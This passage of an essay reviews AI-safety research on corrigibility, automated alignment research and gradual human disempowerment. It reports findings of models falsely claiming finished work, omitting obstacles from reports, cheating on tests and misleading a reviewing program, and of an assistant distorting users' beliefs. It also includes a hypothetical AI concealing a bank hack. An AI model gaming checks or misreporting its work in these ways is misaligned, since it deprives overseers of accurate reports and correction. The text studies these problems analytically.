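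The researcher Wei Dai raised a related doubt in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018). Christiano had proposed training AI on small pieces of a task, partly because a person can judge small pieces more safely. Dai replied that people can't spell out much of what they know about being helpful, just as a translator can apply a feel for a language to a whole sentence but can't spell it out. An AI that learned in small pieces would miss this knowledge and take requests too literally. If asked to make some money, it might hack into a bank without leaving a trace, not knowing that its user would object.

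A reply in the same discussion classed the hack as a failure of competence, not corrigibility. It would be incorrigible only if, for example, the AI had hidden the hack because it expected to be stopped. An ordinary mistake need not take the AI out of the basin, since it would still accept correction once somebody noticed. That answer is reasonable for a bank robbery, which somebody is likely to notice, but an error of 2 cents may go unnoticed and uncorrected even if the assistant remains willing to accept correction.

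### What models report about their own work

Current models sometimes fail to report errors they know about. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, collects figures from developers' own tests. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time. Impossible tasks offer no honest way to succeed, so the rates in ordinary work should be lower. OpenAI also found that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than its predecessor to leave known obstacles out of its reports.

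These failures count against the premise that the AI wants its principal to know. Claude Mythos 5.2 tended to overestimate how new scientific ideas were, but that looks more like an error of judgement. A model with that tendency could report its opinion honestly and still mislead the scientists it worked with. A developer can look for concealment by comparing a model's report with its actions or written reasoning, but can find a misjudgement only by comparing the report with the facts.

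For now, concealment is often the easier of the two to catch. Bowkis and colleagues observe that current models often state bad intentions openly in their reasoning or act in obviously deceptive ways. People can therefore learn of some faults that the model leaves out of its final report. This helps with correction, but it doesn't depend on the model wanting to be corrected.

### When the principal corrects in the wrong direction

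Finding a fault is useful only if the correction improves matters. A user who enjoys flattery may rate an assistant lower for honest criticism, and an obliging assistant will then become more flattering. The correction has worked if the target is what the user wants. Wei Dai asks in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022) whether that target is good enough.

Dai points out that a person and a corrigible AI together form a larger agent, and that this larger agent may have a distorted version of the person's true values. People overvalue the ideology of their time, for example, and powerful people often choose advisers who reinforce what they already believe. For the pair to end up somewhere good, there would have to be a second basin, around human values themselves. But if that basin exists, it would also rescue an AI that learned human values directly and got them slightly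 wrong, so it gives no special reason to prefer corrigibility. (All this assumes that people can be mistaken about their own values, as Dai acknowledges.)

One reply was that corrigibility at least keeps the question open, whereas an AI that had learned people's values directly might lock in its best guess. Dai answered that a person who refuses to hear objections could lock in a mistake just as firmly with a corrigible AI. Another reply was that the basin is wide in some directions and narrow in others, so it works for people who are careful about how they revise their views. Dai thought very few people were studying how to be careful in this way. His objection seems strongest for errors that users come to like, and weakest for errors like the 2 cents, which any household would want to fix if it knew about them.

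### Automated researchers and ten known faults

Correction can go wrong for technical reasons too. Consistency training can reinforce a model's existing misaligned tendencies, and reducing one fault can make another worse. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested how well AI systems handle such problems when correcting other models. They used Claude Opus 4.8 as an automated researcher to repair ten kinds of failure, including sycophancy, deception, reward hacking and hallucination, in small open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters.

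Five automated researchers worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each one surveyed earlier work, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about half an hour on a single processor, and a separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks. The researchers could see each other's results but not the test questions, and could not copy answers from a stronger model. The score was a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if any benchmark did not improve. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

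For all ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the automated researchers had never seen. The improvements also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and to most of the audits in which another AI tried to provoke bad behaviour over several turns. But when the researchers optimised a single benchmark, the result did not generalise. This fits the earlier point about proxies, since a method that only exploits one measure is unlikely to improve scores on several.

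The faults shrank but did not disappear. In two of the study's side experiments on sycophancy, the complete system closed about 23% and 29% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison favored the automated methods, because the people submitted ideas without seeing any scores, while each automated result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Picking the highest score makes the result look better than it is, just as it leads the assistant to overestimate the winning detergent. Chen and colleagues treat the result as evidence that, for about $4 an hour, AI can supply many promising methods for people to refine,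 rather than as a direct comparison.

A smaller experiment comes closer to an AI correcting a model like itself. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, to fix all ten failures at once. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had all of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 used only about 2,400 examples, but it also chose its best version using the same audit, so some of the 65% may come from fitting the test.

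These results support the premise that correction can bring a model closer to what people want, at least for faults that people have already named and learned to measure. They are much weaker evidence that an AI would find its own faults. People chose the ten failures and the benchmarks, and the automated researchers only had to raise the scores. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these automated researchers can't work on a failure that has no benchmark. The benchmarks are also only proxies for behaviour in real use, and the study did not test whether the repairs would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

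Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating by the automated researchers in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the researcher resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its proposals. No cheating attempt became one of the reported methods. The model that confirmed the cheating was again Claude Opus 4.8, so the count may omit cheating that it does not recognise.

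Bowkis and colleagues worry about automated research on questions that people cannot score reliably, such as whether a new model is safe. Training on reviewers' approval will reduce the errors they catch, so the errors that remain will tend to be ones they miss, even if no AI is trying to deceive anybody. Some may be mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested.

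Errors can also enter when researchers combine results that are individually sound. Suppose there is an even chance that a new model is secretly pursuing its own aims, and ten studies find no sign of it. Each study had a 50% chance of missing the problem if it existed. If the studies are independent, the chance that the model has such aims falls to about 0.1%. But if they all share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being wrong, and none could have detected the problem if the assumption is wrong, the chance is about 9%, even though no single study contains a mistake. A team of automated researchers that honestly wanted to find the problem could still report 0.1% if none of them questioned the assumption.

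### Whether the wish to be corrected lasts

Christiano compares a corrigible system to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a stumble does little harm, rather than along a balance beam. He concedes that some small changes to a mind would still make it lose its corrigibility, but hopes that developers can build systems in which such changes are unlikely. He also expects systems to keep wanting correction as they become more capable, because a smarter AI should be better at predicting what its overseer would object to.

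Yudkowsky and Soares expect greater capability to have the opposite effect. Solving hard problems means finding ways around obstacles, and a developer's restrictions are obstacles too. On their view, training an AI to be more resourceful works against training it to stop and accept correction. The trade-off OpenAI described between persistence and unauthorised action in GPT-6.1 Astra is a mild example, though exceeding instructions on a coding task is very different from fighting developers. An AI could also predict that its developers would object to an action without caring about their objection.

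These effects could operate at the same time, and a simple model shows how the balance between them would matter. Let d be the system's divergence, where 0 means perfect alignment and 1 means that the system no longer helps anybody to find its faults. (Above 1, it gets in their way.) Suppose that correction removes nearly 30% of a very small divergence in each round, and a smaller share as the system becomes less helpful, while training and new tasks add an amount b:

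next d = d − 0.3 × d × (1 − d) + b.

| New error per round (b) | Where divergence settles | Starting divergence above which it grows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| 0.08 | It does not settle | It grows from any start |

When b is 0.03, the basin is as broad as Christiano hopes. Systems that start at divergences of 0.2 and 0.8 both end up at 0.11. Doubling b more than doubles this remaining divergence and narrows the basin. When b is 0.08, there is no basin, because correction can never remove more than 0.075 in one round. Even then, the decline would be hard to see, because divergence would take about 30 rounds to rise from 0.4 to 0.6, and the system would appear to have settled for much of that time.

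The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured either effect in a real system. Carlsmith criticises one of the book's central arguments in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, and wants developers to control an AI's options as well as its motivations. In the model, such outside controls would keep some correction going even after the system stopped helping.

Automated research could also strengthen correction, but Chen and colleagues expect this research to slow as faults become harder to observe. Their automated researchers could test an idea in half an hour. A fault that appears only after days of independent work might take many long runs to measure, while improvements in capability would still be easier to score. New errors could then begin to appear faster than correction removes them, even if every system along the way supported its own correction.

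## Whether accumulated errors would cost people control

A household that overpays by 2 cents per purchase has lost money but not control. It can still switch to another assistant, complain to the developer or vote for a law on shopping software. People lose control when such responses stop working and they can no longer change how companies, governments and other institutions treat them. An argument that small errors could lead to this needs five premises:

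1. People delegate many of the decisions that steer their institutions.
2. Some of the errors in those decisions point in the same direction.
3. Correction misses part of them.
4. The errors that remain make it harder for people to correct later ones.
5. People cannot undo some of the resulting losses.

Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give all five only a 33% chance of being true. The experiments on current models mostly concern whether errors lean in the same direction and whether they go uncorrected. Different models often make the same mistakes, selection by sales or ratings can tilt many assistants the same way, and reviewers approve commands they should refuse. But uncorrected errors lead to a loss of control only if they make later correction harder. A household could overpay by 2 cents forever and still be as free to complain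 as before.

### Why institutions serve people in the first place

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe in detail how people could lose the power to correct their institutions. They observe that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, though imperfectly, partly because people steer them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think the more important, though less visible, reason is that institutions cannot function without people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and labour has received about 60% of that output for over a century. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even harmful ideologies need living believers, so those that ruined their own followers tended to disappear with them.

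If AI did most of the work, institutions would need people less. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would lose little revenue if its citizens were unhealthy or badly educated. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, which is funded by income such as oil revenue and can give its citizens less attention. A police force of machines would also have no officers who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

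Competition would push people to delegate even if they saw the danger. A company that kept close human oversight would decide more slowly than its rivals and might lose to them. Governments would fear falling behind one another. Once people expected AI to take over a profession, fewer would train for it, leaving fewer people able to do the work or check it.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between government and the economy can spread harm as easily as prevent it, so a healthy government might fail to restrain a misaligned economy, or the other way round. The tobacco industry, for example, used its profits to shape the law and public opinion. A remedy can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everybody an income, people who had lost their jobs would not starve, but they would depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes.

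In the milder outcome the paper describes, people grow richer in a booming economy but influence a shrinking share of what it does. In the more severe one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many people cannot afford necessities. The milder outcome would be harder to oppose because the usual measures of prosperity would look excellent.

This account supports the premises about delegation and weakened correction better than the others, but it relies largely on historical comparisons. The paper has no estimate of how much influence people lose for each share of the work they give up. The comparison with oil states suggests a tendency, with exceptions such as Norway, which was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. The figures for wages and spending describe an economy that still depends heavily on people. They indicate how much influence people could lose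 but don't show that the loss has begun.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that society can drift away from what people want even if every AI system follows its instructions. In their account, the drift gets its direction from competition, and from incentives that already reward harmful products, which AI would pursue more effectively. Their argument therefore doesn't depend on AI systems making small errors in a shared direction, and proof that such errors average out would not refute it. Small errors could still make this drift worse by favouring the same companies that competition favours, or by hiding the problem from people who would otherwise object.

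### Whether aligned advisers would raise the alarm

In a forum discussion of the paper, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted that people would lose control in this way if developers could cheaply align each AI with the person it served. He expected people to ask their AI advisers where a proposed way of running a company or a country would lead, and to reject any that would leave them powerless. He thought self-interest would be enough, because shareholders, directors and politicians want to keep their power and would each act on such a warning without needing an agreement with the others.

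Greenblatt assumes that developers have solved alignment, but approximately aligned advisers would be less reliable. Suppose each adviser has a 90% chance of noticing that a plan would cost people control. If 100 company boards consult advisers that make independent mistakes, about 90 boards will be warned. If they all consult copies of one model that make the same mistakes, there is a 10% chance that no board will be warned. The remaining 90% chance of a warning is still fairly good, so shared errors weaken Greenblatt's reply but don't refute it.

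One of the paper's authors answered that companies and governments develop and deploy most AI, and that even prime ministers and chief executives often serve the institutions they lead. An AI that worked within a government's controls might tell a citizen that the government needed reform, then decline to help reform it. Another participant thought that an AI devoted to satisfying people's preferences could not give them wisdom they did not want. If an official asked how to follow the rules and avoid embarrassment, for example, the AI would give good advice on how to do that.

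A warning may also be useless to someone who cannot act on it alone. One author imagined neighbouring states in an arms race, each with a loyal AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race. But they might also find cleverer ways to commit to threats, while states with weaker diplomats might refuse a complicated deal for fear of losing power under it. The author was unsure which would happen, and thought it depended on whether collective problems become easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together.

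Greenblatt and his critics also disagree about how long people would have to keep giving up resources to stay in charge. Suppose two equally large companies compete, and only one keeps people in control of its AI. If that company loses 10% of its size once as a result, its share of their combined size falls from 50% to 47% and stays there. If it loses 10% relative to its rival every year, its share falls to 26% after ten years and 4% after thirty. Greenblatt expects something closer to a one-time loss. His critics expect continuing losses, partly because people who insist on strong evidence that a system is safe will keep losing time to people who do not.

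### What owners and voters could still do

Fabien Roger, another AI safety researcher, asked how shareholders would lose their purchasing power. Most shareholders know little about what their companies do but still receive the profits, and he saw no reason for this to change if AI ran the companies. He also asked what would stop a politician from winning an election by objecting that people were starving while the economy built gold statues to AI. He wanted a concrete story in which shareholders, voters and corrupt politicians all failed to protect their own interests.

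Kulveit and colleagues cite a historical argument against relying on ownership. The English landed aristocracy was in a strong position at the start of the industrial revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs. The comparison shows that existing owners can lose out when an economy changes quickly. But the aristocracy lost power to other people, so the comparison does not answer Roger's main point that power is more likely to end up with a few people than with no people at all.

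Whether that counts as a reply depends on whose control is at stake. If a few hundred owners directed all the AI, humanity would still have influence over its future, but people who had lived on wages would have very little. Greenblatt and Roger both consider such concentration a serious danger, but they expect it to have different causes and remedies.

Roger's politician would have the best chance of winning where people were visibly suffering. In the milder outcome, people are richer than ever, and a candidate would have to campaign against a loss of influence that few voters had noticed. By the time hardship made the campaign popular, the government might have less need to respond to voters. They would therefore have to object while they still had leverage, before they had suffered much of the harm.

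### What 1.5 million conversations reveal

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with *Gradual Disempowerment*, gives small errors a larger role in the argument. Sharma and colleagues expect people who work with AI to compete with people who work alone before AI competes with people directly. Those who work with AI may win because they are faster, even if their work consistently departs from the values that people working alone would have expressed. More and more economic and cultural work would then reflect values that people do not hold. Unlike the original argument, this version depends on the errors sharing a direction.

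The study itself measures only how often a conversation with Claude could lead an individual user astray. Sharma and colleagues call someone "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. The researchers could seldom tell from a transcript what a person values, so they mostly rated the potential for such harm. They separately looked for signs that it had happened, such as a user who regretted sending a message Claude had written.

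The sample was 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest on four levels from "none" to "severe". Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human rater's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale. The approximate figures below for "moderate or severe" come from the numbers of conversations that the researchers grouped for closer study.

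| Potential harm | Severe | Moderate or severe | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI distorts what the user believes | 0.076% | about 0.5% | 0.048% |
| The user leaves moral judgements to the AI | between 0.01% and 0.076% | about 0.5% | none detected |
| The user leaves personal decisions or actions to the AI | between 0.01% and 0.076% | about 0.9% | 0.018% |

In some of the severe cases, Claude told users that everyday events proved a conspiracy against them. In others, it wrote all of a user's romantic messages, and the user sent them unchanged. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for harm, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Software made up about 40% of use, so the overall rate would rise if people used Claude less for programming and more for personal advice.

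Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases of potential belief distortion daily at the measured rate. Over a year, that would affect nearly 28 million people if each case involved a different person, or 76,000 if the same people came back every day. The researchers examined separate conversations and did not follow users, so they cannot distinguish between these possibilities or test their claim that repeated episodes compound.

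The false beliefs may also differ from user to user, because Claude most often distorted beliefs by agreeing with what the user already suspected, and users suspect different things. One user came to believe in a surveillance plot and another in a divine mission. Such errors can badly harm the people involved without moving public opinion in any particular direction. Moral advice could have a more consistent effect. In one group of conversations, Claude called users' partners toxic or manipulative and told the users to leave. If it tended to give that advice whatever the facts, more couples would separate. But the study did not compare how often Claude recommended leaving and staying, so it does not measure whether Claude favored leaving.

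Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose, especially around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The share also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a change in subject matter cannot fully explain the increase. More vulnerable people may have started giving ratings, or users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. The increase roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but the researchers do not attribute it to them.

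Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm, and to those in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief. But ratings were lower than average when the transcript showed signs that a user had acted or judged against their own values, often with regret. Ratings therefore seem to fall when users recognise an error and to rise with some errors they don't recognise.

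In a separate test, the researchers used a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had it choose among up to 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering replies. Its choices did not much change how common such replies were, at least on these prompts.

Neither low nor high rates would settle whether Kulveit and colleagues are right. Even if rates are low, a citizen who holds accurate beliefs and acts on them may have no influence over a government that does not need her work or taxes. High rates might not be due to AI, since people also take bad advice from friends and other sources. Measuring how much AI adds would require comparing its users with similar people who sought help elsewhere.

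### When a slightly misaligned agent is worth using

Delegating to AI advisers and assistants may be better than not delegating, even if every one of them still diverges somewhat from what people intend. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) analyse this choice for a single principal in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*. Whether to delegate depends on how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match the principal's, and what they call its "reach", the range of decisions and options available to it.

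In one example, Alice must decide whether to open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 points with equal probability. Opening it gives her 2 points on average, so she would open it. Bob can first rule out one of the two numbers that are not in the box. If he shared Alice's values, his choices would earn her 2.33 points on average.

But Bob's values differ from hers. Half the time he values opening the box at 4 points more than she does, and half the time at 3 points less. His choices then earn her only 1.92 points. Bob's information is worth 0.33 points to Alice and his misalignment costs her 0.42, so she should decide for herself. With slightly less misalignment, she should let Bob decide. (Herrmann and colleagues use a different score, which makes the gap look wider because their total omits some of Bob's correct choices.)

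The number of options a person has access to can matter more than either. In another example, Alice has access to three boxes and would get 0.67 points on average if she chose sensibly. Bob has access to five boxes and would get 1.9 points on average. He could keep a full point each time and still leave Alice with more than she would get by choosing for herself.

Trusting an agent with every possible decision is much more demanding. Herrmann and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a principal who never expects to lose by delegating must agree with the agent's preferences once she knows its beliefs and values. Even a slight bias violates this condition. If the purchasing assistant is willing to pay 2 cents extra for a favoured brand, the household loses a cent whenever that brand's product costs 1 cent more and is otherwise identical. The theorem therefore rules out delegating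 every decision to such an assistant without any expected loss, but a household may not need that guarantee.

If the assistant saves the household time worth 50 cents on each purchase, delegation is still worth 48 cents a purchase after the 2-cent loss, or $48 a year. Refusing to delegate because of the bias would therefore be a mistake. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that principals could also try both options repeatedly and keep the better one. This led to the best policy in simulations, though Herrmann and colleagues warn that trial and error becomes less suitable as the stakes rise.

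### How every household can gain while all of them lose

The calculation changes if one household's gain depends on what other households do. Suppose each of the 100 million households makes 10 of its 100 yearly purchases from small suppliers. The assistant slightly favours a large retailer and moves one of each household's ten purchases to it. Nobody minds, but the small suppliers lose 10% of their sales and cannot survive losing more than 8%. After they close, the large retailer has less competition and raises its prices by 3%, which costs each household $60 a year.

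The table shows one household's yearly gain or loss compared with a country where everybody still shops for themselves.

| | Other households shop for themselves | Other households delegate |
|---|---|---|
| This household shops for itself | $0 | −$60 |
| This household delegates | +$48 | −$12 |

The household is $48 better off if it delegates, whatever the others do, because its own purchases are too few to save a supplier. If every household reasons this way, each ends up $12 a year worse off than if nobody had delegated, a total loss of $1.2 billion. A household that tried both options would correctly learn that it does better by delegating, but it could not see the collective loss in its own results.

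An honest adviser could predict the closures and still recommend delegation, because the household cannot prevent them by doing its own shopping. The adviser would help more by proposing a rule for all assistants. If the large retailer gained sales only because of a fault in the assistant, the developer could fix the fault in every copy, and each household would keep nearly all of its $48.

A rule would be harder to agree on if the assistant had no fault. Suppose the large retailer really is a few cents cheaper on the purchase that moves to it, and each household wants the cheaper product. A perfectly aligned assistant would then buy it, and the suppliers would still close. To prevent this, households would have to accept a limit on what their assistants may do for them. Kulveit and colleagues have this kind of problem in mind when they say that aligning individual systems is not sufficient.

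They propose several responses, including mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, taxes on AI revenue, and AI delegates that represent people's interests in fast-moving negotiations. They expect limits on AI to be mostly temporary, because a country that adopts them may fall behind one that does not. The more a restriction costs, the more companies gain by avoiding it. In the shopping example, preventing the closures is worth $60 a year to each household, so the households could afford a fairly expensive rule. A single government could impose it if shoppers and retailers could not easily avoid it by trading abroad.

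### Losses that people cannot undo

A rule introduced after the suppliers had closed would not bring them back. Suppose an existing supplier can survive on 92% of today's sales, but nobody will open a new one without expecting 115%, because a new owner also has to pay for premises and stock. If the developer corrects the assistant before the closures, sales return to 100% and the suppliers survive. If it makes the correction afterwards, demand still returns to 100%, but that is too little for anyone to open a new shop. Nobody replaces the closed suppliers, even though the developer can correct the assistant in a day.

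The delay before correction therefore matters more than the size of the daily error. If small suppliers lost an extra 2% of their original sales each year, they would reach the limit after four years. A developer could save them by correcting the assistant after three years, but not by waiting until the sixth. The low-stakes assumption does not rule out such a lasting loss, because the purchases cause it only in combination.

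A government could still reverse the loss of small shops by paying people to open new ones or by breaking up the large retailer. Kulveit and colleagues worry that people could also lose the power to make the government act, because it would no longer depend on their work, taxes or obedience. A country would find it much harder to recover from its people losing influence over the legislature than from losing its small shops.

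Oppressive governments have fallen partly because they needed people to run them, and people could refuse. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could remove this dependence. They also quote Atoosa Kasirzadeh's hypothesis that many small harms might gradually weaken a society until some shock caused an irreversible collapse. Under her hypothesis, each harm could be reversible, as long as enough of them remained uncorrected when the shock came. Neither argument includes a measured threshold, so nobody can say how much influence people could lose and still recover it.

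AI could also make some losses easier to reverse. If a ministry's AI systems still accepted correction, a new government could change how the ministry worked by giving them new instructions, without having to persuade or replace thousands of officials. But that would help most people only if they could still decide who gave the instructions. A small group that controlled the systems could use the same obedience to keep everyone else out of power.
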